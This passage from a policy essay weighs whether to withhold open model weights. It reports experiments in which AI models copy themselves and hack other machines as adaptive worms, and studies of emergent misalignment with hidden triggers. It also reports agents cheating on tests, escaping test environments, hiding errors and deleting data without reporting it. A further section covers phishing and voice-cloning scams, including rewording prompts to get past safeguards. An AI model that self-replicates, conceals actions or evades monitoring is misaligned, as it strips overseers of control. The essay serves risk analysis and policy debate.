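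| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed, February 2026) | developer's servers | 29 of 36 (81%) |

The closed models couldn't copy their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. An escaped closed model could therefore also use open weights, leaving a weaker open model behind as a substitute.

The copies could also hack other machines and copy themselves again. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and spread to three more in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, using a different kind of flaw to hack each one. The researchers then stopped the last copy, which was working and could have continued. In repeated trials with Qwen3.5-122B, success was rarer further down the chain, at 9% for the second copy and 6% for the third.

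The targets were easy to break into. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, and each website held the login details for the computer it ran on, which real websites rarely do. The model was also given the target's address, and the target had chips powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication outside tests is probably finding reachable, badly protected machines with such chips on the open internet.

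Refusals were also an obstacle. Qwen3.5-122B declined 77 of its 124 first attempts, often calling the task unauthorised access, and 327 of 421 attempts at the third machine. When a copy refuses, its branch of the chain ends, so refusal training could help contain a model that nobody has tampered with, but anyone who deliberately launched a self-copying model would remove the refusals first.

### Worms that carry their own model

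A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks. WannaCry disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, but patching the flaws it used was enough to stop it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that carries an open-weight model and works out a new attack for each machine.

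They released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers and small internet-connected devices, and left it alone for seven days each time. On average it gained administrator-level control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. The worm also read public security advisories and used them to exploit three flaws published after its model's training ended. It sometimes rewrote its own code to get past a local security control.

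Copies on small devices, which can't run a language model, sent their questions to copies on machines with powerful chips. If one of these machines went down, the others took over. The model was an unmodified 2025 release that fits on one 80-gigabyte chip. Guan and colleagues argue that earlier tests underrated small models because these models lack knowledge more than reasoning. The surrounding software made up for this with a library of attack techniques, tools for the fiddly steps, and a record of what had already failed.

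That software helps a good deal, and the researchers have withheld much of it. They also planted at least one flaw in every machine, ran no active defences, and supplied the worm's first computing power from outside the network. They deliberately did nothing to hide the worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the experiment as better evidence of adaptation than of stealth, and notes that patching, cancelling stolen passwords and isolating infected machines would still interrupt the worm's spread.

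In October, Anthropic looked at whether such a worm could run without powerful chips. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, consider cheap household devices, which are numerous and badly maintained. They split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each. The model ran, but it produced 0.39 tokens a second and the researchers had to split it by hand, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

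Zhou and Freeman then released an AI-driven worm into a simulated network of eight machines set up to resemble Android devices. Of the open models they tested, only GLM-5.2 completed every step, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer managed many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. These smaller models improved when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% afterwards. Zhou and Freeman predicted that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

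Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software launched the worm, its instructions were to spread, and the target machines required no password. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed. The lack of passwords is a less serious problem than it seems, because Guan and colleagues had already shown a small model breaking into machines, and Anthropic was mainly testing installation.

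A bigger problem is that GLM-5.2 was not copying itself. According to the Chinese report, it installed a model with 8 billion parameters, presumably the largest that such devices could hold. GLM-5.2 could spread but was too large for the devices, and the models small enough to fit couldn't reliably spread. The danger Anthropic describes requires a single model that can spread reliably and run on the devices it reaches.

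### What a population would need

Hardware costs still keep self-copying models far from forming a large, capable population. Air and colleagues put the rent for a single A100, enough to run Qwen3.6-27B, at $1 to $2 an hour. Running a thousand copies for a year would cost about $9 million to $18 million. An established criminal business might pay that, but a new rogue agent would first have to earn the money, and any cloud company that noticed could close the accounts.

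A top open model such as GLM-5.3 needs much more hardware. It has 753 billion parameters, so at one byte each it needs at least ten H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At the $2.50 to $4 an hour per chip implied by Air and colleagues' prices, one installation costs $25 to $40 an hour, or about $220,000 to $350,000 a year. Heavier compression would reduce this, and one installation can serve several agents at once. Still, a thousand installations would need about ten thousand H100s, and renting or stealing that many would leave traces.

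Running copies on hijacked household devices avoids rental costs but provides very little computing power. The Chinese report gives Anthropic's calculation for Kimwolf, a real network of more than two million hijacked devices, mostly cheap television boxes and routers. If an AI worm took over all of them and used 15 for each copy, it could run about 133,000 copies, with a combined output equal to roughly 40 H100s. Renting that many H100s at the prices above would cost $100 to $160 an hour.

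Each copy would also be very slow, writing 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. AISI allows a model 2.5 million tokens for one short hacking task. A copy would need about 74 days to write that many, though using up the allowance would take less time in practice because it includes text the model reads. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double over a period of days. If it doubled every three days, 15 infected devices would become two million in about seven weeks, provided the worm kept finding vulnerable devices and nobody slowed it down.

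### Would it matter if one got loose?

An escaped open model would be weaker than the models that companies and governments still control, especially if it were small enough to hide. Defenders could use stronger models, on far more chips, to find the copies and fix the flaws they exploit. This is a good reason to doubt that rogue copies would take over the economy or outsmart everyone looking for them.

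That argument is weaker against ordinary damage. WannaCry had no intelligence, and the NotPetya worm caused over $10 billion in damage the same year. A worm that keeps inventing attacks could cause similar damage without competing with a frontier model, because the hospital it hits may not be using one either. It could also spread before companies notice it. Air and colleagues estimate that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

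People also disagree about who would start the copying. AISI has seen no model try to replicate spontaneously in its tests, and whether a model would try to escape is a separate question from whether it could. But a person can launch a self-copying agent on purpose, and in all three of the 2026 experiments a person told the model to spread. This makes the danger more likely, but also largely a form of cyberattack, which is already part of the case for restriction. Replication adds persistence, because a criminal who regrets launching the worm, or is arrested, may be unable to stop it.

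Many criminals would see that loss of control as a drawback. A ransomware gang wants to choose its victims and collect payment, and a worm that spreads on its own and attracts security companies' attention would make both harder. A state seeking disruption, or someone careless, would have less reason to hold back.

### The level at which withholding would help

Self-spreading software with a built-in model is an unusually clear case of open weights adding to the risk. Without downloadable weights, its makers would have to steal a model or depend on a company that can cut them off. But withholding the next open model would now do little to reduce this risk. Qwen3.6-27B and the 2025 model that Guan and colleagues used are already public, and the remaining obstacles, such as finding suitable machines and surviving attempts to remove the software, don't obviously depend on the next release.

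A rule aimed at frontier models would also tend to restrict the wrong ones. The largest models are the most capable but need servers that people can trace, while a worm needs a model small enough to run on the machines it infects. A 27-billion-parameter model might therefore deserve closer testing for this danger than one 28 times its size.

Developers have mostly relaxed their policies on autonomous replication. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic's safety policy once listed it as an ability that would trigger stronger safeguards, and that the 2026 version dropped it from those thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't hold up releases. These changes are easier to defend for companies that keep their weights closed, because their models would have to steal the weights before they could copy themselves, a barrier that doesn't exist once a developer publishes the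 weights.

Withholding would start to make sense for a model that can complete the whole chain on common, hard-to-trace hardware, against machines whose owners are trying to keep it out, and leave more than one lasting copy for each copy removed. A developer would have to test this with the model's refusals removed and good supporting software added, since Guan and colleagues showed how much that software helps. The threshold for withholding would be higher for a large model, because people could find its servers. Even then, delay would help less with television boxes than with browsers, since many of the boxes never receive a security update.

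## Is misalignment a reason to withhold weights?

Most of the harms considered so far begin with a person who wants to do damage. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, so it could cause harm even when everyone involved means well. The argument for withholding weights on this ground has four steps:

1. Training can give a model aims that nobody chose, and tests before release may not reveal them.
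2. A model with such aims may do serious harm, especially if it works for long periods without supervision.
3. A developer who discovers the problem in a closed model can monitor the model, retrain it or withdraw it from everybody at once.
4. Nobody can do this for published weights, so a developer should keep them back until it has good reason to trust the model.

The argument assumes that closed developers watch their models, but they don't always. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments in 2026, Reuters (2026) quoted a critic who was more worried because neither company seemed to have been watching at the time.

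It may also overstate the harm of permanence in this case. A criminal who removes a model's refusals won't want them restored, but a misaligned model harms its honest owner, who has good reason to install a corrected version. Some owners won't notice the misalignment, though, and others may tolerate a model that breaks rules because it gets results. Owners can also accidentally make a model less safe by fine-tuning it, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss the change.

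### Aims that come from fine-tuning

Someone who downloads a model can also give it harmful aims, even by accident, as Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and got code containing a security flaw, with no warning. None of the examples mentioned ethics or relations between humans and AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a chosen set of these, about a fifth of its answers were plainly malicious. For instance, it said that AIs should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice to users who said they were bored.

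When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the fine-tuned model behaved normally elsewhere, so the flawed code alone didn't cause the broader misbehavior. The model probably learned something more general from the original examples, roughly that it was the kind of assistant that harms the people it works for. In another version, the model gave malicious answers only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

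Later work found easier ways to produce the effect and to reverse it. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by training open-weight models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about sports. It appeared even in a model with 500 million parameters, tiny by current standards. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside the model that they linked to villainous characters in its training text. Strengthening the pattern made the model's answers more misaligned. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

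These results are good evidence that a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's general behaviour in ways nobody planned. They are weaker evidence for withholding weights, because the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed model, through a service that OpenAI sells. Casper and colleagues note that several other studies of harmful fine-tuning also used such services. The developer of a closed model can at least inspect the training data and shut down the altered model, although flawed code might not look suspicious.

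The experiments also measured answers to questions, and a model that says AIs should rule over people isn't necessarily able to work towards that or inclined to keep trying. Someone who wants a harmful agent doesn't need emergent misalignment, because they can remove the model's refusals and tell it what to do. That is misuse, and it belongs with the arguments about hacking and self-copying software.

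The hidden trigger is more worrying. Casper and colleagues point out that open models often pass through many people in several countries before they reach a user, and any of those people could insert a harmful behaviour. A company could easily reduce this danger by downloading only from the original developer and checking that the files match the developer's. This doesn't help if the original developer inserted the behaviour, but a customer of a closed model has to trust its developer in the same way.

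### Open and closed models side by side

Most of the current evidence about misbehaviour concerns reward hacking, in which a model passes the checks on its work without doing the work as intended. Irregular, the security company that ran GLM-5.3 through simulated attacks in October 2026, also tested whether the model obeyed restrictions, explicitly telling it not to output code from memory. According to Pogorelec, the model repeatedly reproduced memorised code word for word and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular warned that if a developer rewards such answers in training, the model may learn to break instructions more often.

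Pogorelec gives no rate for these violations. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, but in tests that didn't forbid it, so its results don't show whether GLM-5.3 is worse than those models.

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

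| Model | Weights | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | closed | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | closed | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | closed | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | closed | 62.8% |

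The open models, including ones from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, did much worse than the best closed models but better than the two worst closed ones. The uncertainty is large, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Still, the differences among closed models are larger than any consistent difference between open and closed, which suggests that a company's training methods matter more than whether it publishes the weights.

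The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* supports this, reporting cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. A Chinese news report on the study, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives the rates for five closed models, each of which made 475 attempts at hacking tasks. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, with the others in between. Mythos Preview was the better hacker of the two, and CyberScoop reports that cheating didn't rise with capability. The researchers thought the cheating came from how developers train and align their models.

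The gap between open and closed models is much clearer for hijacking by hidden instructions. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on Gray Swan's results, puts the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds at 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, both open, but 2.3% for the closed Gemini 4 Argon. A hijacked model follows an attacker's aims and has none of its own, so this is more a security flaw than a case of misalignment. It's a good reason for a business to choose its model carefully.

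OpenAI has also published cases of its own agents misbehaving. In September 2026 it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports from the previous six months. Kanchwala explains in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the cases arose while OpenAI was training and evaluating unreleased models. Agents hid errors, misused login credentials and moved files online. In October the company disclosed four more cases, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical", and Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that it took months to discover or disclose them.

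Nobody can use these cases to rank companies, because a company that reports more will look worse. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the US wouldn't cover such events, so companies can choose whether to disclose them. Misbehaviour by a downloaded model is even less likely to become known, since the developer has no logs to examine and whoever runs the model may prefer not to report it.

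### Why cheating is weak evidence about loss of control

Gray Swan lists its cheating test under "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer correct, stop or withdraw an AI system. Cheating is only loosely connected to this. A model that cheats is usually still trying to finish the task it was given, but by a method that wasn't allowed. It stops when the task ends, and these tests provide no evidence that it would resist being corrected or switched off.

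Cheating rates also depend heavily on the situation, so they don't look like a measure of fixed aims. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated 33.0% of the time when the instructions included nothing about cheating. The rate fell to 8.5% when the instructions included a detailed list of forbidden behaviour and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, though four models cheated more. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that 33% of agents cheated when they saw no earlier work by teammates, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

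The setting can also push a model towards breaking rules. In one of AISI's tests, a mistake in the set-up made the task impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute and set off a security alert, but did no damage. OpenAI and Anthropic blamed their own incidents on small operational mistakes that left internet access open, and on tasks that were too hard or impossible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Both companies had an interest in a harmless explanation, but it fits what AISI saw.

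There is some reason to treat cheating as an early warning. InternetUA reports an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. This resembles emergent misalignment, except that the models learned to cheat rather than to write flawed code. If the result holds for other companies' training methods, a developer that finds a high cheating rate should look for worse problems before publishing a model's weights.

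A low rate is only modestly reassuring, because AISI found that models didn't always admit to cheating when asked, and that reading a model's written reasoning didn't catch every case.

### Where the worst incidents happened

People who oppose restriction can point out that the worst known incidents involved closed models. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The Next Web (2026) reported in August that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped test environments and hacked real companies. The open-weight Kimi K3 also found an internet connection that its testers had left open by mistake and used it to reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It cheated on its test but didn't hack anyone.

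The incidents with closed models happened even though their weights were private. A developer has to run a model to train and test it, and some of the most dangerous mistakes may happen at that stage, when the model is working inside the company on powerful computers. Rules on how companies test and supervise their own agents would help prevent those mistakes, but a rule about publication would not.

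Yaron Singer, who heads a company called Frontier, read the Kimi incident the opposite way. The American models were unreleased, or testers had deliberately lowered their safeguards, while anyone could already download Kimi K3, which Singer called "a very good hacking model". That is a fair point about hackers, but it has less to do with misalignment, since the worry is that people will direct the model to attack others.

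The most capable models are also closed, and a model presumably has to be very capable before it could escape human control. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in *Import AI 465* that the gap between open and closed models may be wider than test scores indicate, because open models can look strong and still cope less well with unfamiliar problems. Evading people who are trying to stop it is an unfamiliar problem for a model.

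The reply is that open models lag closed ones by only some months. The lag does give the world a warning, because any ability that makes loss of control possible should appear first in a closed model, which the developer can still withdraw. But it gives much less warning about models' aims than about their abilities. If misbehaviour depends on how a company trains its models, as AISI's researchers think, we can learn little from a well-behaved closed model about how an equally capable open model from another company will behave half a year later.

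### Learning from mistakes

Outside researchers need weights for much of the work that might make models safer. With a closed model, they can send prompts and read answers. With the weights, they can also look at the model's internal activity, alter it and see what changes, or retrain the model and repeat the experiment. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek R1 in 2025 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Turner and colleagues' studies also depended on open models. Wang and colleagues could examine GPT-4o's internal activity because they worked at OpenAI.

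Withholding weights would leave the study of a model's aims largely to the company that sells it. The open letter Microsoft published in July 2026 went further and claimed that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards. Anthropic denied that they necessarily do.

How much research a restriction would prevent depends on its scope. Emergent misalignment showed up in very small models, so a rule that covered only the next frontier release would still allow a lot of useful work, though some kinds of misalignment may appear only in the most capable models. Developers could also give the weights of a restricted model to selected researchers, but then they would choose who examines their models.

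People who favour restriction also appeal to learning. Developers usually find a model's faults after people start using it, but they can't recall weights they have released. Outsiders may find faults the developer missed, and the next version can be better, but the faulty one stays in circulation. That hardly matters if the fault is cheating on coding tasks. If the model could evade people trying to shut it down, though, the mistake might be impossible to correct.

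Misalignment is mainly an argument for withholding the weights of future models. Today's open models break rules, but the evidence doesn't show that they persistently pursue goals of their own, and the owner of each copy can still switch it off.

### A result that would settle it

Anthropic favours mandatory testing that would cover alignment, but its statement doesn't specify a result that should stop a release. Choosing one is hard because an alarming enough result would count against releasing the model in any form. If a model tried to sabotage its users whenever it could, selling access through a website would be reckless too.

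Misalignment justifies withholding weights only if a developer's supervision can contain the danger and an ordinary owner's cannot. A test could run the same model on long, realistic tasks, once with the developer's monitoring and once with a typical company's protections. The tasks would give the model chances to avoid correction, such as disabling a monitor, concealing its actions or starting a copy elsewhere, without instructing it to take them. The result would be decisive if the model repeatedly took those chances and succeeded under ordinary protections, while the developer's monitoring reliably stopped it. The behavior would also have to persist after retraining, or return after the kind of light fine-tuning that customers do.

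Neither Irregular's test nor Gray Swan's comes close to this. A model might also recognise the test and behave well until it was over. Developers may be losing one of their best ways to check for this. OpenAI told Fortune that the written reasoning of its Astra model revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour than before. If monitoring stops working, closed models lose much of their advantage over open ones. Misalignment would then be a reason to delay the model, whether or not the developer planned to publish its weights.

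## How much do scams and voice cloning depend on open models?

Scams and voice cloning don't seem to depend much on open models. Fraudsters can get a persuasive email or a copied voice from closed services that cost a few dollars a month and do little vetting. An open model gives them similar abilities without an account that a provider could close, but official loss figures don't show how often they use one.

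### What AI does in a scam

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* describes voice cloning with two neural networks. The encoder turns a recording into numbers that represent the voice's distinctive features, and the decoder combines those numbers with new text to produce speech in that voice. The encoder has already learned how voices differ, so it doesn't need retraining for each new person. According to *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023), a few seconds to a few minutes of audio is enough to clone a voice.

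A scammer can clone a person's voice from a video the person posted online. In a "distress" scam, the scammer then phones a relative in the cloned voice and asks for money, perhaps for bail or a hospital bill. Scammers also clone the voices of company bosses to order payments, and of celebrities to advertise fake investments.

Scammers use language models for the written part of a scam. A phishing email tricks the reader into clicking a link or giving away a password, and spear phishing does this with a message written for one person. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes romance scammers using chatbots to write fake profiles and scripts, and investment scammers using them to produce thousands of conversations that all look different. Europol, the EU's police agency, describes voice bots that call people in large numbers and pass promising targets to human fraudsters in its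 *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* (2026).

Much of a scam has nothing to do with AI. The scammer needs phone numbers, advertisements, a way to receive money and usually people to talk to victims. Americans lost $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, more than to any other scam. The FBI attributes it largely to organised gangs in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to do the work. AI could let these gangs reach more victims with fewer workers, but they don't need it to run the scam.

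### How well the fakes work

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mostly around universities. The researchers told participants to expect targeted marketing emails and randomly assigned them to four groups. The first group got an ordinary scam email. The second got an email that human experts had written to appeal to students and researchers. For the other two, an AI tool searched the web for information on each person, built a profile and wrote an email to match, with a person helping the tool in one of the groups.

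Of the people sent an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked the link. The click rate was 54% for the experts' email, 54% for the fully automated AI emails, and 56% for the AI emails with human help. The experiment shows that AI can write a much better phishing email than the ordinary kind. It doesn't establish that AI was exactly as good as the experts, because with only about 25 people in each group, the true rate for the automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 73%.

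Cost probably matters more than the click rate. The experts could send one email to their whole group because everyone in it was connected to a university. A scammer with a more varied list would have to write many emails, whereas the AI tool already writes a new one for each person. Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large.

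The team did all this with closed models. GPT-4o did the web research and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails. Simple rewording and repeated attempts got past the safeguards, and the models never refused to research a target. The team also tried Meta's open Llama 3.1 but didn't send the emails it wrote. Someone with an open model could also fine-tune it on the scam emails that worked best, which the team didn't attempt. These models are two years old, and today's open models can presumably write at least as well.

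Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service, ElevenLabs, to clone the voices of 220 people from two recordings each. Then 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was that person's clone, listeners judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. They rarely mistook two different people for the same person, even when the researchers had chosen similar voices (the typical listener did so 11% of the time).

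Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They recognised 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did better on longer clips. The clips averaged only about five seconds, so people might detect a clone more often during a long phone call.

The listeners didn't know the people they heard, and a mother may be better at recognising her own son's voice. But the listeners were calm, and the second group knew that some voices were fake. A parent who thinks their child is in trouble may not listen as carefully.

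The best-known political fake was also made with ElevenLabs' software. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire got a call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. ElevenLabs' plans with instant cloning started at $5 a month.

### Safeguards on commercial cloning services

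Closed services could make voice cloning much harder to misuse by checking that the person being cloned has agreed to it. In 2025 the nonprofit Consumer Reports tested six services, using existing audio of an employee. IT Brew (2025) reports that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked the user to tick a box, or make a similar declaration, confirming the legal right to clone the voice.

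The other two had real checks. Resemble AI required a live recording, but NBC Miami reported that the testers got past this by playing old audio from a computer. Descript required the speaker to record a specific consent statement, which is hard to fake unless the scammer first clones the voice on another service.

If one service lets anybody clone a voice, scammers can use it to fake consent on the services that check. An open speech model could do this too, and it would still be available after every company had improved its checks. For now, though, scammers don't need one. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* urges companies to use technical checks to verify consent and argues that services with minimal safeguards may already be breaking consumer protection law.

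Even with poor checks, a closed service can trace and ban a customer who misuses a cloned voice, though this works less well against a gang that deals in stolen identities.

### Speech models anyone can download

VibeVoice, which Microsoft released in August 2025, has the clearest history of misuse of any open speech model. It can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers. Most speech models can't do this because they divide sound into too many pieces. VibeVoice uses only 7.5 pieces a second, so 90 minutes takes about 40,000, which a language model can process at once. The language model follows the text and the flow of the conversation, and a second component fills in the details of the sound.

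VibeVoice is tiny compared with a frontier model. Its largest version has 7 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GLM-5.3, and a smaller one has 1.5 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the larger version needs about 14 gigabytes of memory, which a good gaming graphics card has, and the smaller one needs about 3. Both fall below the 10-billion-parameter threshold in the US government's 2024 definition of dual-use foundation models.

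Open models also sound good. *Achieve Long-Form Multi-Speaker Audio Without Stitching* reports that listeners in Microsoft's own study gave the 7-billion-parameter version an average of 3.75, against 3.38 for ElevenLabs' V3 model. A developer's own test is weak evidence, and a voice that sounds good isn't necessarily an accurate copy of a particular person's voice. The article also mentions two other open models, Fish Speech S2, which covers more than 80 languages, and Kokoro, which has only 82 million parameters. Kokoro is small enough to run on almost any computer, but it uses ready-made voices and doesn't clone new ones.

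On 5 September 2025, eleven days after VibeVoice was released, Microsoft announced that people had used it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", without saying how. An early version of the notice, which survives in a copy of the project, said Microsoft had disabled the project page "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Nobody could guarantee that for a model people had already downloaded. The current notice on the project page of Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) says only that the company removed the code for generating speech.

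The withdrawal did little to stop people using the model. Somebody had made a public backup by 4 September, and the licence let anyone share copies. One copy of the largest version, *VibeVoice-7B-hf*, was still available in August 2026. Microsoft's page still links to the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

Microsoft had been more careful with VALL-E 2, a voice-cloning model it described in 2024. It published the research but did not offer the model to the public. This kept VALL-E 2 away from scammers, but it probably didn't prevent many scams, because cheap commercial cloning services were already on sale in 2023. Withholding a speech model helps victims only if scammers can't easily get another one.

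### What the loss figures show

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about a million complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. In its annual report, the center counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all reported losses.

| Type of scam | All reported losses, 2025 | AI-related losses | Share |
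|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier) | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Posing as the government | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Fake jobs and job applicants | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |

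Distress scams, the kind people most often associate with voice cloning, accounted for just over $5 million.

These figures could be far too low. PPC Land explains that analysts label a complaint as AI-related only if the victim mentions AI. Only 803 of 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing did so, as one would expect when readers can't tell whether AI wrote an email. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise how much AI may be involved. Some errors could instead inflate the figures, since a victim fooled by a human impersonator may later decide that the voice was a clone.

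The Consumer Federation of America put the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's, so the estimate seems to multiply reported AI losses by the same factor as all other losses. It corrects for victims who never complain, but not for those who complain without knowing that AI was involved.

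The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) counted $15.9 billion in reported fraud losses for 2025 in its testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). That includes $3.5 billion lost to scammers posing as somebody else. The testimony doesn't give the share of losses that involved AI, and its totals can't be added to the FBI's because the FTC's database includes reports from the FBI. Europol calls fraud the fastest-growing area of organised crime and describes many uses of AI, but its chapter on online fraud doesn't estimate how much money AI accounts for.

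None of these figures separates open models from closed ones, and doing so would be difficult. A victim doesn't know which program produced a voice, and a phone call usually leaves no recording for an investigator to test. So the lack of evidence against open models doesn't show that scammers rarely use them.

The most direct evidence comes from Europol, which cites industry intelligence that criminals often rely on jailbroken public language models. Europol treats this reliance as a weakness for criminals, who could presumably remove it by switching to their own copies of open models. Europol also describes malicious language models on the dark web, built or adapted to work without the usual filters. Some of these could well be altered open-weight models.

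### Remedies that work whatever the model

A scam has to reach its victim and then collect the money. Measures at either point work whether the voice is cloned with a closed service, cloned with an open model, or belongs to a human impersonator.

Phone companies use call authentication, a system of digital signatures, to confirm that a caller is entitled to the number on the screen, which makes it harder to pose as someone's bank. Authentication doesn't show whether the voice is real, and it doesn't help if the scammer has a genuine number. In October 2025 European police arrested seven people who had rented out 40,000 SIM cards, registered to people from over 80 countries. Fraudsters had used the service to open more than 49 million online accounts. Seizing those cards probably did more against fraud than withdrawing a speech model would have.

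Authorities can also trace scam calls to the companies that let them into the phone network. The FTC sent warnings to more than 30 internet phone providers that had carried illegal calls from abroad, and it thinks this significantly disrupted the scams. Scammers also reach people through ads, and Europol complains that large technology platforms face no penalty comparable to a bank's loss of its licence. Enforcement by the platforms can apparently help. Google said reports of scam ads using AI deepfakes fell by 90% after it changed its policies, according to PPC Land.

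Banks can delay or freeze payments to scammers. In 2025 an FBI team worked with banks on 3,900 cases in which criminals had tried to take $1.16 billion, and froze $679 million of it, or 58%. Delaying large or unusual payments would give the bank and the customer's family more time to notice a scam. Banks can also stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, and families can agree to hang up and call back on a number they know, both at little cost.

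These measures work less well when the victim pays in cryptocurrency, because nobody can simply reverse the payment. About three-quarters of the AI-related losses in the FBI's report involved cryptocurrency. But victims often have to buy it with money from a bank, and these scams tend to last for weeks, so there is usually time to step in. In 2025, an FBI operation contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment scams, 78% of whom didn't know they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that the operation saved them $226 million, according to PPC Land.

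Watermarking is less promising against phone scams. A watermark is a signal in generated audio that software can detect later. It could help investigators show that a recording came from a particular service, but a person on the phone can't hear it, and Barrington and colleagues note that checking calls in real time is still technically hard. Open models weaken watermarking further. VibeVoice's safeguards included an audible disclaimer that the speech was AI-generated, but people who run the model on their own computers can presumably disable the step that adds it.

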